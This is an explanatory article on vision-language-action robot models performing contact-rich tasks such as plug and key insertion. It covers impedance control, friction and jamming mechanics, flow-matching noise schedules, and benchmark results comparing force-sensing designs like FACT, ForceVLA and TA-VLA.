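# Safety and alignment of vision-language-action models in contact-rich manipulation

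## What is a vision-language-action model, and what counts as contact-rich?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. Engineers usually build one on top of a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, was an early milestone. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how RT-2's designers added robot movements to a vision-language model's vocabulary, so that it could answer a picture and a request with a movement much as it had answered with words.

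Older industrial robots repeat paths an engineer programmed for one product on one line. A VLA can attempt a task described in a sentence, with objects and layouts that vary. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained one base model on data from many robots, then adapted it to fold laundry, clear tables and assemble boxes. Small errors in force usually don't matter in jobs like these, but they do when a robot seats a key in a lock. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of only 39 percent for π0.5, the successor to π0, on five tasks of inserting, pressing and wiping.

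### From an instruction to the motors

When someone asks a robot to push a plug into a socket, the request passes through a vision encoder, a language-model backbone, an action generator and a low-level controller before any motor turns. *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example of the first three components, a Microsoft Research model of about five billion parameters for two-armed robots.

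The software shrinks pictures from up to three cameras to 256 by 256 pixels. The vision encoder cuts each picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network then maps those lists into the space the backbone uses for words, so the backbone processes the pictures and the instruction as one sequence. At this stage the system can link the word "plug" to a region of the image.

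The robot's readings of its own body, called proprioception, enter the model separately. According to Xu and colleagues, these readings can include the position, speed and torque of each joint, the position and orientation of the hand, and the opening and grip force of the gripper. Many models use only some of these. In π0, for example, the robot's state is a set of joint angles, with no measurement of force.

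The action generator, or "action expert", takes the backbone's output and the robot's state and produces the motion. In Rho it is a network of 542 million parameters, roughly a tenth of the whole model. For each arm at each time step, it outputs ten numbers: three for how far the hand should move, six for its orientation and one for the gripper opening. None of these numbers specifies a force, so how hard the hand presses depends on how later stages of the system carry out the motion.

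Most current models output an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions produced all at once. A chunk covers about one second in Rho, and π0 generates 50 actions at a time for robots that run at up to 50 commands a second. The operator can have the robot execute the whole chunk or only its beginning. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes a 552-billion-parameter model, uses chunks of 16 commands on a simulated benchmark and executes eight before the model plans again. Chunks make motion smoother, and the large network doesn't have to run at every step. But the later commands in a chunk are based on an out-of-date image, which matters little when the robot is moving above an empty table but more when a plug has just caught on the rim of a socket.

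Parés-Morlans and colleagues set out the remaining stretch, from command to motor, for their own single-arm robot. Their VLA issues commands 15 times a second, each one a small displacement and rotation of the hand. A trajectory generator fills the gaps with a smooth path, and a controller follows that path 1,000 times a second, so about 67 controller cycles pass for every command. The controller uses impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper around a commanded position. In each cycle it computes

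acceleration command = planned acceleration − k_p × (position error) − k_v × (velocity error),

where k_p sets the stiffness of the imaginary spring and k_v the strength of the damper. A model of the arm's inertia converts this acceleration into a force at the hand, and the geometry of the arm converts the force into a torque for each joint motor.

In free air, the hand reaches the commanded position, so the position error shrinks and the controller's spring-like force fades. If a socket rim blocks the hand, the error remains and the arm keeps pushing. The position command then produces a force that no part of the VLA computed.

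### How the model acquires its motions

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. People demonstrate a task, the robot's computer records images, states and motions, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles what the demonstrator did in the same situation. People usually demonstrate by teleoperation, controlling the robot remotely. Parés-Morlans and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each task with a hand-held device that pushes back on the operator's hand, so the operator could feel the contact.

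Copying has a difficulty built into it. Two demonstrators may pass an obstacle on different sides, and a network that outputs the average of the two paths will hit the obstacle. Flow matching, the method in both π0 and Rho, gets round this by learning to turn random noise into an action step by step. During training the computer takes a demonstrated chunk *a* and a chunk of pure noise *ε* and mixes them:

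x_t = t·ε + (1 − t)·a, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, the value of t, the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and predicts the difference ε − a, which points from the demonstration a towards the noise ε. In use, there is no demonstration, so the action generator starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step opposite to the predicted direction.

If the demonstrated value of a single number is 0.2 and the noise is 1.2, the difference is 1.0. Rho takes ten steps, so with perfect predictions each step subtracts 0.1 and the value ends at 0.2. ScaleVLA takes four larger steps. Different noise can lead to a different valid motion, such as passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right, so a robot may move differently when it faces the same scene twice.

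Vision-language-action models are first pretrained on large, mixed data from many robots and tasks, then post-trained for a particular robot or job. Black and colleagues pretrained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, then post-trained it on datasets ranging from five hours for the simplest tasks to 100 hours or more for the hardest. They used both kinds of data because a model trained only on the rougher pretraining mixture works clumsily, while one trained only on polished demonstrations sees few mistakes and so learns little about what to do when something goes wrong. Rho adds an intermediate stage of training on a few hundred hours of varied tasks on one type of robot, which Bagaria and colleagues found roughly halved the task-specific data needed for a given success rate.

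Laboratories disagree about whether to train on mistakes. Bagaria and colleagues cut the faulty stretches out of their recordings of three robots. They report that π0.5 was pretrained with such stretches but trained without them afterwards, and that π0.7's training data includes them with a label. If Black and colleagues are right about recovery, the choice matters directly for contact-rich tasks, because a model trained only on smooth insertions has no example of how to back out a jammed plug.

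### Which tasks are contact-rich

Nearly everything a robot arm does involves touching something, so "contact-rich" needs a narrower meaning. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) calls a task contact-rich when success requires dynamic and sustained physical contact with the environment and that contact closely links motion and force. In sanding, for example, the pressure on the sander affects how it slides, and its path over a curved surface changes the pressure.

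Simple pick-and-place does not count as contact-rich, because once the fingers have closed on an object such as a cup, it stays put in the grip and the robot only has to move its hand to the right place. Obstacle avoidance is also excluded, since the robot can finish the task without touching anything and any contact is accidental. Throwing, hitting and catching involve large forces, but they are excluded because those forces last only an instant.

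Tool use counts as contact-rich even when the grip on the tool never changes, because the contact that matters is between the tool and the object it acts on, such as a knife and a carrot. A task can also become contact-rich partway through. When a robot plugs in a connector, carrying the plug across the table is pick-and-place and the last centimetre is insertion, so a success rate for "handling connectors" could refer to either part or both.

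Zhang and colleagues sort research on contact-rich manipulation into four types: assembly and insertion, the most common; work on surfaces, such as polishing and wiping; manipulation of objects such as doors and boxes; and physical interaction with people, including massage and help with dressing. A contact-rich task is not necessarily difficult. Erasing a whiteboard is contact-rich, but Parés-Morlans and colleagues found that their spring-like controller kept the eraser on the board largely by itself, so the VLA did not have to reason about force.

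In Zhang and colleagues' definition, "dynamic" means that the contact changes during the task. In mechanics, the word normally means that inertia matters, and its opposite is quasi-static motion, which is slow enough that inertia can be ignored. A task can be contact-rich and still quasi-static. Campolo and Cardin (2023), in *A Basic Mechanical and Geometric Framework for Quasi-Static Manipulation*, give mechanical assembly as a standard case of quasi-static manipulation because the inertial forces are so often negligible.

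*Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) gives the mechanical condition as a force balance, in which the contact forces on the object, gravity and any other outside force must sum to zero at every moment. A plug moving slowly into a socket meets this condition, and so does a cup being lowered onto a table. The forces can balance even when they are large. For example, a plug jammed hard against the rim of a socket hardly moves, though the arm may be pressing on it with all the force the controller allows.

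Speed is therefore the wrong test. What sets the plug apart from the cup is that success depends on regulating force. *Self-supervised Physics-Informed Manipulation of Deformable Linear Objects with Non-negligible Dynamics* (2026) lists rope knotting and cloth folding among the successes of quasi-static methods, and notes that these methods work out the effect of an action mainly from the object's geometry. Geometry takes a robot a long way with a towel. It does not reveal whether a key has reached the end of its lock. The border is not perfectly sharp, since Zhang and colleagues include deformable objects in their contact-rich categories, but most cases fall clearly on one side. (Robot safety standards use "quasi-static contact" for something else again, contact that traps and presses a part of the body. "Clamping contact" is a less confusing name for it.)

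### Measuring contact

A force on a rigid body can push it along three axes and twist it about the same three. Engineers call the three forces and three torques acting at a point, such as the robot's wrist, a wrench. A wrist force sensor measures all six. Parés-Morlans and colleagues mounted theirs between the arm and the gripper and read it 400 times a second, which gave the VLA 27 readings for each of its steps.

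In a good plug insertion, the measured force stays at zero during the approach, rises when the plug touches the socket and starts to align, drops almost to zero as the pins slide in, and climbs sharply once the plug is fully seated. Most of this is invisible to a camera because the body of the plug hides the holes.

Because of its position, a wrist sensor misses some contact information. It measures only loads beyond the wrist, so it can't detect an elbow pressing against a person, though torque sensors in the joints can help. If two fingers squeeze an egg equally from both sides, the forces cancel before they reach the wrist. The sensor's six readings also don't show how the load is spread, so a tool resting flat and a tool digging in at one corner may be hard to tell apart.

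Tactile sensors fill some of these gaps. They sit in the fingertip or skin and measure how contact is distributed over a surface. In GelSight sensors, which are popular in robot learning, a small camera films a soft pad from behind as it deforms. Such sensors can detect sideways drag, the first signs of slip, and pressure concentrated on a fragile edge. Zhang and colleagues still regard force and torque sensing as the main basis for keeping contact forces within bounds, with touch as a source of early, local warnings.

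### A safe plan and a safe touch

Safety also has two meanings, which Zhang and colleagues separate. Semantic safety means that the robot chooses a harmless plan, for instance by refusing a dangerous instruction or keeping away from something fragile. Physical contact safety means that the force, speed and place of contact stay within set limits while the robot carries out the plan.

A robot can plan a task well but apply unsafe force, and the reverse can also happen. For example, a robot asked to erase a drawing from a whiteboard may sensibly pick up the eraser, find the drawing and stroke across it, but damage the board by pressing too hard. Another robot, asked to wipe a table, may plan poorly and start wiping the side of a plastic cup standing on it. If its force is capped at a low value, the cup slides a few centimetres without causing harm.

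Zhang and colleagues describe a harder case. A robot is told to wipe the table without pressing the cup, but the model mistakes the cup for part of the table. The plan passes a check because wiping is allowed, and the hand drives into the cup. The first sign of trouble is a spike in the contact force. They present this as a valid plan that fails physically, but their definition of semantic safety includes recognizing fragile objects, so the robot has arguably failed semantically as well.

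It is therefore risky to treat a model's good behaviour in language as evidence about force. Developers can put a limit such as "do not exceed 5 N" in the instruction, which improves the plans that models produce. But Zhang and colleagues, whose literature search ended in August 2025, knew of no study showing that such wording alone reduces the forces measured on a real robot.

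## Why is contact harder than moving and placing?

A force limit such as 5 N is hard to keep because most VLAs command positions, and the resulting force depends on what the hand runs into. Setting a cup down 2 mm from the intended spot doesn't matter, but with the same error a plug hits the rim of its socket, and the robot presses against the rim as it tries to reach the commanded position. Villani and De Schutter (2007) warn in *Force Control* that under pure position control this force can build up until the motors reach their limit or a part breaks.

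Better planning alone won't solve the problem of contact. Villani and De Schutter say that fitting parts together by position alone requires accuracy about ten times finer than the parts' own tolerance, so parts made to 0.1 mm would need positioning to about 0.01 mm. The arm itself may be that precise, but the robot's description of its surroundings rarely is. Schimmels and Peshkin note in *Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly* that under position control, a small misalignment at best leaves the parts unassembled and at worst damages them or the robot.

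Hogan's *Impedance Control* (1985) gives a physical reason why contact is harder than moving and placing. Along any one direction, an arm can impose either a motion or a force on an object, but not both, because the object's response determines the other. Hogan concluded that controlling position alone or force alone is inadequate, and that the controller should also set the relation between them, as impedance control does.

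### The spring between command and contact

Along one direction, and for slow motion, the controller's imaginary spring and damper give a force at the hand of roughly

F ≈ K·(x_cmd − x) + D·(v_cmd − v),

where x_cmd and v_cmd are the commanded position and velocity, x and v the actual ones, K the arm's stiffness and D its damping. Once the hand and the command have both stopped moving, the damping term is zero and the force is simply stiffness times the gap.

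The object gives way a little too, so the arm and the object act like two springs joined end to end. Their combined stiffness is

K_total = K_arm · K_object / (K_arm + K_object),

and the force is K_total times the distance by which the commanded position lies beyond the undisturbed surface. An arm and an object of 100 N/mm each combine to 50 N/mm. The softer spring dominates when the two differ greatly. An arm set to 0.5 N/mm has a combined stiffness of 0.50 N/mm against a steel block of 1,000 N/mm and 0.48 against a rubber one of 10 N/mm, so the robot hardly needs to know what it is touching. For an arm set to 100 N/mm the corresponding figures are 91 and 9, a tenfold difference in force for the same command.

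When contact is stiff, even a short delay in reacting can produce dangerous force. Suppose a model issues commands 15 times a second, or every 67 milliseconds, and the hand is moving at 50 mm/s when it meets an unexpected surface just after the cameras have taken a picture. The commanded position travels another 3.3 mm before the model can react. At a combined stiffness of 50 N/mm, that produces about 167 N, roughly the weight of 17 kg, compared with about 1.7 N at 0.5 N/mm.

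This calculation leaves out the impact itself, the damper and the network's computing time, which adds to the delay. Action chunks can add much more. If the robot executes eight commands before the model receives a new observation, the commanded position travels 27 mm, and even the soft arm presses with about 13 N.

The low-level controller is far quicker. It runs 1,000 cycles a second, and the hand moves only 0.05 mm in each. But it only applies the spring law, which doesn't distinguish a mistaken contact from an intended one. Hogan assumed a similar arrangement, with a high-level planner whose commands are effectively open-loop, meaning sensor readings don't correct them during a movement. The spring therefore has to limit the force in the first moments of contact. Villani and De Schutter argue for some softness in the hardware as well, because feedback can only respond after an error has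 occurred.

Faster models would shorten the delay, but the arm's own weight also limits how quickly it can correct itself. In *Rigid Part Mating*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Whitney (2004) considers a peg that lands on the bevelled rim of a hole and has to shift sideways as it slides in. With an error of about 1.3 mm and an approach speed of 254 mm/s, the arm would have to follow sideways movements of up to 50 cycles a second, which Whitney judges impossible for any arm of practical reach. The torque needed rises with the mass and the square of the arm's length, and falls with the square of the time allowed. Whitney estimated that, for the same torque, a whole human arm needs about nine times as long as the hand alone. Slowing the approach to 50 mm/s lowers the requirement to about 10 cycles a second by the same formula, but that is still above the 7.5 cycles a second that 15 commands a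 second can describe.

### What softness costs

Many jobs need substantial force, and to produce it at low stiffness, the model has to command a position far beyond where the hand can go. Suppose a plug needs 30 N to overcome the friction of its socket. At a stiffness of 50 N/mm, the model has to command a position 0.6 mm beyond the point where the plug is stuck. At 0.5 N/mm, it has to command one 60 mm beyond that point, deep inside the wall.

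If the plug then suddenly gives way, the arm lunges towards that distant point. The energy stored in a spring is F²/(2K), so at the same force the soft setting stores 0.9 joules and the stiff one 0.009. Without damping, 0.9 joules would bring 3 kg of moving arm to almost 0.8 m/s. Strong damping prevents most of this, but it also resists quick movements that the task may need. *Stiffness Isn't Everything* lists energy storage as an advantage of soft mechanical connections, along with steadier force control and less damage in accidental contact. Stored energy helps a robot absorb shocks, but it is a hazard when a stuck part comes loose.

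A soft arm is also less accurate before it touches anything because, as Villani and De Schutter point out, disturbances such as joint friction push it further off course. A disturbance equivalent to 2 N at the hand moves an arm with a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm by 4 mm, enough to miss a socket, but moves a 50 N/mm arm by 0.04 mm.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on a real arm in *TDC*. They trained a VLA-based model in simulation to open a microwave, insert a peg, wipe a whiteboard and open a door, then ran the same model with different controllers. With equal stiffness in all directions of movement, it succeeded in 36 percent of 80 trials at a low setting, 65 percent at a setting four times as stiff and 51 percent at one sixteen times as stiff. In another 20 trials at each setting, a person pushed or moved the object during contact, and success fell from 60 to 40 to 10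 percent as stiffness increased. No single setting had the highest success rate in both sets of trials. The trials with disturbances were easier in one respect, because they started with the robot already in contact.

The best results came from setting the stiffness separately for each direction. To wipe a whiteboard, the controller pressed into the board with a constant 4 N, held the hand stiffly along the surface to overcome friction, and let it tilt freely to follow the board. The model succeeded in 95 percent of the undisturbed trials and 90 percent of the disturbed ones. Too small or too large a difference in stiffness between directions lowered the success rate. On the microwave, the model succeeded in 30 percent of trials when all directions were equally stiff, 85 percent when the stiff directions were four times stiffer than the soft ones, and 40 percent when they were sixteen times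 stiffer.

So a robot can be soft as long as it can identify which directions should be soft. Those directions depend on the geometry of the contact, which changes during the task. For example, a door handle has to turn about one axis before the door can swing about another. Yang and colleagues' model predicts the directions from images, while a person sets the stiffness and force values by hand.

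### Friction and the stuck peg

Friction complicates the choice of direction. An eraser pressed against a board with a force F_N doesn't slide until the sideways force exceeds μF_N, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If F_N is 4 N and μ is 0.5, that threshold is 2 N. An arm with a sideways stiffness of 0.5 N/mm reaches it only when the commanded position is 4 mm ahead of the actual position.

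Engineers picture the limit on friction as a friction cone, centred on the line perpendicular to the surface. The tangent of its half-angle is the friction coefficient μ, so a μ of 0.3 gives a half-angle of about 17 degrees. The surfaces stick while the contact force points inside the cone. They slide when the force reaches the edge, and friction then opposes the motion with a force of μF_N, where F_N is the normal force. A push that points inside the cone can't start a slide however hard it is, because pressing harder raises the available friction in proportion.

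The same thing happens in a hole, where it can defeat a robot that simply pushes harder. As Whitney describes it, a peg first crosses the bevelled rim, then touches the hole at one point, and then usually at two, with its tip against one wall and its side against the opposite edge of the opening. Suppose the robot pushes straight down with a force F along a line that misses the peg's axis by a distance e. The push tends to tip the peg with a torque F·e. If the peg has entered to a depth l, the two contact points resist the tipping with sideways forces of F·e/l each. Each of these creates friction of up to μ times its size, so the peg advances only if

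F > 2μ·F·e/l, or more simply l > 2μe.

Pushing harder does not free a jammed peg, because the maximum friction grows in proportion to the push. If the push is 5 mm off the peg's axis and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the peg jams when it is less than 3 mm into the hole. At 2 mm, a 20 N push meets up to 30 N of friction, and a 40 N push meets up to 60 N. At 10 mm, the 20 N push meets only 6 N. A peg is therefore most likely to jam just after it enters the hole, and the remedy is to move or redirect the push.

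Wedging is worse than jamming because the line between the two contact points lies inside both friction cones, so the walls squeeze the peg between them and no insertion force can move it. Whitney's condition for wedging is a tilt greater than c/μ radians, where c is the gap between peg and hole divided by the hole's diameter and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 10 mm hole and a μ of 0.3, that tilt is about 1.9 degrees with a gap of 0.1 mm and about 0.2 degrees with a gap of 0.01 mm. *On disengaging a peg from a hole*, a thesis on robotic assembly, describes jamming as easy to correct by changing the direction of the force, and wedging as deforming the parts.

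Whitney argues that planning ahead to prevent errors is worthwhile for large motions, but not for the fine motions that fit parts together, where the engineer should expect errors and arrange for the assembly to succeed anyway. One classic way to do this is the remote centre compliance, a springy mount between wrist and gripper. Its springs act as if they held the peg by its tip, so a sideways force shifts the peg without tilting it. In Whitney's data, hardly any insertion force remains once the peg has crossed the rim of the hole.

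The mount needs no sensor and responds faster than a computer can reposition an arm. But Villani and De Schutter note that engineers have to design one for each task, that it works only for small errors, and that it can't guarantee low forces. These limits make it a poor fit for a robot that is supposed to attempt any task someone describes in a sentence.

### Counting the ways things can touch

At any moment each contact is open, sticking or sliding, and the contact mode is the list of these labels for all the contacts. *Grasping and Manipulation*, an online textbook chapter from Modern Robotics, points out that a contact imposes the same number of equality constraints whatever its label, but the label changes how they are divided between motion and force. In three dimensions the total is three. A sticking contact prevents all three components of relative motion and leaves the force free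 to vary within the friction cone. A sliding contact prevents only motion into or out of the surface, and friction determines two components of the force. An open contact leaves the motion free, and all three force components are zero.

When a contact changes from one label to another, some of these constraints switch abruptly from motion to force or back. A plug that arrives a tenth of a millimetre to one side may slide in, while one a tenth of a millimetre further over catches on the rim, and the two cases need different actions from then on. In free space, nearby starting points usually lead to nearby results, so a model can get by with a rough average of its demonstrations. Near a change of contact it needs examples from both sides. (The same jumps undermine many mathematical safety guarantees, as Zhang and colleagues note.)

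With three labels per contact, k contacts allow up to 3^k modes, or 9 for two contacts and 59,049 for ten. A hand with several fingers can easily reach ten contacts when it turns an object against its palm. Three labels are also a simplification, as *Dynamic On-Palm Manipulation via Controlled Sliding* (2024) counts four for motion in a plane, where a contact can slide left or right, and a continuous range of sliding directions in three dimensions. With four labels, ten contacts allow over a million combinations. *Lyapunov stability analysis of rigid body systems with multiple contacts* (2022) gives this growth as the reason that mode-by-mode analysis of motion works only for moderate numbers of contacts.

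These totals are upper limits, and geometry rules out most of the combinations. For example, a rigid box can't lift one corner off the table and slide the other three in unrelated directions. *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* reports that the number of contact modes for one rigid object grows only as N^d, where N is the number of contacts and d is the number of independent ways the object can still move. For a free cube d is six, for a cube between two tight walls it is three, and for a cube in a tight square pipe it is one. In practice there were usually between 50 and 400 modes, few enough for a computer to list. However, the paper's planner assumes that the fingers never slide on the object, so a hand that deliberately lets an object slip has more possible modes.

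A task also needs a sequence of modes, and 100 options at each of five stages allow ten billion sequences. *Contact Mode Guided Sampling-Based Planning for Quasistatic Dexterous Manipulation in 2D* (2020) identifies this growth as a central difficulty, along with the fact that positions in which two surfaces exactly touch make up zero volume in the space of all positions, so picking positions at random will never produce one. *Contact Modes Are Strata* (Kyaw and Kelly, 2026) makes the related point that each contact a robot maintains confines its motion to a surface with fewer dimensions. For example, a free block can move in six independent ways, but only in three while it lies flat on a table.

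Planners can exploit that structure. In simulation, Kyaw and Kelly's planner found a way to turn a cube in a many-fingered hand within seconds, without being given a contact sequence. So planning through contact can be feasible despite the large numbers, at least with an exact model of the shapes involved. A VLA has no such model and doesn't list modes. It has to learn the relevant distinctions from demonstrations, which cover only a few of the possible sequences.

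Knowing the exact shapes of objects isn't always enough to predict what will happen when they touch. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts* (2016) describes a well-known problem with rigid-body models that include friction. In some states several contact modes satisfy all the equations, and in others none does. What a real object does in these states may depend on tiny deformations that the rigid model leaves out.

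### What the camera misses

Cameras are most useful before the plug reaches the socket. In Parés-Morlans and colleagues' recordings, the commanded movements are large and varied in free space but shrink to almost nothing during contact. At that point, the corrections that matter are smaller than a millimetre, successive images look nearly the same, and the plug blocks the wrist camera's view of the holes. In their key-insertion task, the lock was completely hidden and the keys looked identical but had different lengths, so no image could show when a key was fully inserted.

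An outside camera may have a clearer view, but it captures less detail. If a picture 256 pixels wide covers the 32 cm over which the researchers placed their targets, each pixel spans 1.25 mm, which is too coarse to show reliably whether a plug is lined up.

Even a perfect view would not show how hard the robot is pressing. If a steel block has a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm, raising the force on it from 5 N to 50 N dents it by an extra 0.045 mm, which no ordinary robot camera can detect. If the model receives both the commanded and the actual position of the hand, the gap between them gives a rough measure of force. For a 30 N push, the gap is 60 mm on the soft arm and 0.6 mm on the stiff one, so force is easier to estimate from position on a softer arm, although joint friction makes the estimate less accurate.

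A force sensor measures the contact more directly, but stiffness affects its readings too. Whitney notes that a misaligned soft arm gives small force signals, oscillations and uncertainty about position, while a stiff arm gives large signals but may become unstable. Friction also limits what the robot can infer from the readings, because a sticking contact can carry any force inside its friction cone. A plug caught on the rim and a plug halfway into a tight socket may both push back with 20 N along the same line. To tell them apart, the robot also needs to know how far the hand has advanced and how the force has changed over the last second or so.

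## How do current models fail in contact, and does force sensing help?

When images can't show whether a plug has caught on the rim or gone halfway in, a force sensor might. Several teams have added force readings to VLAs and report large gains. But Parés-Morlans and colleagues at Stanford found that a training change that uses no force readings improved π0.5 more than two published methods of adding them.

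The two designs came from *ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *TA-VLA* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The Stanford team rebuilt both on π0.5 and compared them with plain π0.5 and its own method, FACT. In each comparison, one Franka arm with a force sensor at the wrist had to insert a power plug, a USB connector and a key, push a button until it locked, and erase a mark from a whiteboard. Every version started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task.

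Each version attempted each task 40 times, with a random target and starting arm position and a 60-second limit per attempt. Counting the side experiments, the robot made almost 2,500 attempts, far more than is usual in this field. But with 40 attempts, a measured success rate of 50 percent could easily reflect a true rate of 35 or 65 percent, so a ten-point gap on a single task is weak evidence of a real difference.

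### Two kinds of failure

In a precision failure, the robot can't make the small corrections that contact requires. When inserting a plug into a socket, for example, it lands the plug on the rim slightly misaligned, and the force climbs and stays high while the arm keeps pressing. In a force failure, the alignment is right but the robot doesn't respond properly to the contact force. The plug slides in, but the hand stops before the plug is fully seated, so the sharp final rise in force never occurs.

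Robots can also apply too much force. In one key insertion, the robot kept pushing after the key reached its hard stop. In a success rate, this counts the same as a half-inserted plug, although the half-inserted plug is harmless and forcing the key may break something.

The researchers classed the plug and USB tasks as depending mainly on precision and the other three mainly on force. The look-alike keys made one of the force tasks hard to solve by sight, and the button demonstrations ruled out pressing as hard as possible.

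### Why small corrections get too little training

The Stanford team traces precision failures partly to how flow matching adds noise during training. For each training example, it mixes a randomly drawn proportion t of noise into the demonstrated action, and the noise schedule sets how often each value of t comes up.

The network learns different things at high and low values of t. When the mixture is almost all noise, it contains hardly any information about the demonstrated action, so the network learns the rough motion that suits the images and the instruction. When the mixture is nearly clean, it already contains the rough motion, and the network learns to remove the small remaining error. In use, the action generator moves from the noisy stage to the clean one, so later steps can correct an early error, but an error in the last step stays in the action.

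A leftover error of half a millimetre is harmless when reaching across a table, but in contact the demonstrated corrections are smaller than a millimetre, so the error can be as large as the correction. The usual training schedule rarely covers the final stage of denoising, where t is near 0. π0 and π0.5 draw t from a Beta distribution whose density grows with the square root of t, so only about 9 percent of draws (0.2^1.5) fall below 0.2.

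The team replaced this with a logit-normal schedule, which researchers already used for generating images. The computer draws a number z from a standard normal distribution and sets

t = 1 / (1 + e^(1.5 − z)).

Half of the values then fall below 0.18, and about 55 percent fall below 0.2, six times as many as before. The network, the demonstrations and the number of training steps stay the same.

To check the explanation, the researchers tested both schedules on 20 plug demonstrations kept out of training. The new schedule reduced the error in the reconstructed motion by 5 to 13 percent for movements under 5 mm, but by only 2 to 7 percent for movements of 12 to 20 mm, as the explanation predicts. These reductions are modest, but they can matter when a difference of a tenth of a millimetre determines whether a plug goes in or catches.

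### Feeding force into the action generator

Force readings are hard to train on because they stay close to zero for most of a demonstration, and a single reading means little without the ones before it. If a developer simply adds them as inputs alongside the images and joint positions, the network can easily learn to ignore them.

FACT therefore treats the newest readings separately from the older ones. It averages the 27 readings from the current step into one wrench, and a small network turns those six numbers into scaling factors for every layer of the action generator, so the current force changes how strongly each layer responds to its other inputs.

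The network receives the previous two seconds of readings as 30 tokens, one per command step. A token is a list of numbers that the network processes as one item in a sequence. This history helps the network distinguish a steady push from a sudden knock. Training does not update the force-processing parts when the force is below 0.5 N, which keeps them from fitting sensor noise recorded in free air.

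### What raised the success rate

| Version | Plug | USB | Button | Key | Whiteboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 15% | 100% | 39% |
| π0.5 with new schedule | 50% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 56% |
| FACT (new schedule and force) | 57.5% | 47.5% | 75% | 60% | 90% | 66% |
| ForceVLA, rebuilt on π0.5 | 32.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 40.5% |
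| TA-VLA, rebuilt on π0.5 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 97.5% | 37.5% |

The new schedule raised the average by 17 points, and force sensing added another 10. Parés-Morlans and colleagues see this as support for their two types of failure, but the results match those types only loosely. The schedule was meant to fix precision, but its largest gain came on the button task, which is a force task. Its gains on the plug and USB tasks, 20 and 10 points, were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Pressing a button probably needs fine movements too, so many tasks may involve both types of failure.

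The force readings helped where the researchers expected. Adding them to the new schedule raised the success rate by 17.5 percentage points on the button (seven more successes in 40 attempts) and 22.5 points on the key (nine more). It did not raise the success rate on the USB connector.

Results on GR00T N1, a model from another developer, fit the two types better. The new schedule alone raised the success rate for plug insertion from 40 to 65 percent, but key insertion changed little, going from 15 to 12.5 percent. Adding force sensing raised key insertion to 35 percent.

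Before any changes, the older π0 did much better than π0.5 on two of the tasks, scoring 45 percent to 15 on the key and 47.5 percent to 12.5 on the button. A newer model that is better at general household tasks may therefore be worse in contact, and a developer who switches models can't assume that earlier contact tests still hold.

Force input could not improve the success rate on whiteboard erasing, because plain π0.5 succeeded in all 40 attempts without it. The robot's soft, spring-like controller held the eraser against the board. The other versions failed a few times because they placed the eraser where it missed part of the mark.

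### Replacing the force readings with noise

Adding a force input may raise a model's success rate even if the model doesn't use the force readings, because the added network parts can improve training in other ways. To test for this, the Stanford team retrained each force-aware version with random numbers in place of the sensor readings and used random numbers in the trials too. If a model relies on force, its success rate should fall.

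| Version | Plug, real force | Plug, noise | Key, real force | Key, noise | Button, real force | Button, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-VLA | 30% | 22.5% | 15% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| ForceVLA | 32.5% | 40% | 42.5% | 15% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| FACT | 57.5% | 40% | 60% | 5% | 75% | 17.5% |

TA-VLA's success rate did not fall significantly on any task, and on the key task it was higher with noise. ForceVLA's fell significantly only on the key task. So on most of these tasks, these two "force-aware" models were barely using their force readings. FACT's success rate fell sharply on the key and button tasks, so it clearly depended on the readings there, but its drop on the plug task was not significant.

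The drop overstates how much force contributes, though, because the noise itself did damage. With noise, FACT scored 5 percent on the key, far below the 37.5 percent of the same model with the new schedule and no force input. The increase from 37.5 percent without force to 60 percent with it is a fairer measure of the value of force.

A badly designed force input can do similar harm even with real readings. When FACT was given only the current force reading instead of a two-second history, its success rate fell to 30 percent on the plug, 20 percent on the key and 12.5 percent on the button. All three rates are lower than with no force input. Without the history, the network has little information to distinguish a caught plug from one that is sliding into the socket.

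The findings on ForceVLA and TA-VLA apply to the Stanford versions, which differ from the originals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed TA-VLA for joint torques, but the Stanford team gave it wrist readings. Both designs were also built for π0. When the team returned to π0, ForceVLA raised success at plug insertion from 32.5 to 55 percent but still gave no gain on the key or the button. FACT reached 70 percent on the plug.

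The new schedule also raised the success rate of TA-VLA, a rival design, by about 20 percentage points on each of the three tasks. It raised the success rate of ForceVLA, another rival, on the plug and button tasks but lowered it on the key task, from 42.5 to 30 percent.

### What developers measure, and where they add it

Designs differ first in how they measure contact. FACT uses a wrist sensor. ForceVLA uses the robot's own estimate of the wrench at the hand, which may be less precise than a direct measurement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues avoid the sensor by working out joint torques from the electric current in each motor. A force F at the hand produces joint torques of

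τ = JᵀF,

where J is a matrix that describes the arm's geometry. The method is cheap, but the estimates drift as motors warm up and depend on good calibration.

*FD-VLA* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no force measurements after training. The model learns to infer a force token from camera images and the robot's state, with real sensor readings as the training target. In their trials, the success rate was 61.1 percent with the inferred token and 51.1 percent with the encoded sensor reading in its place.

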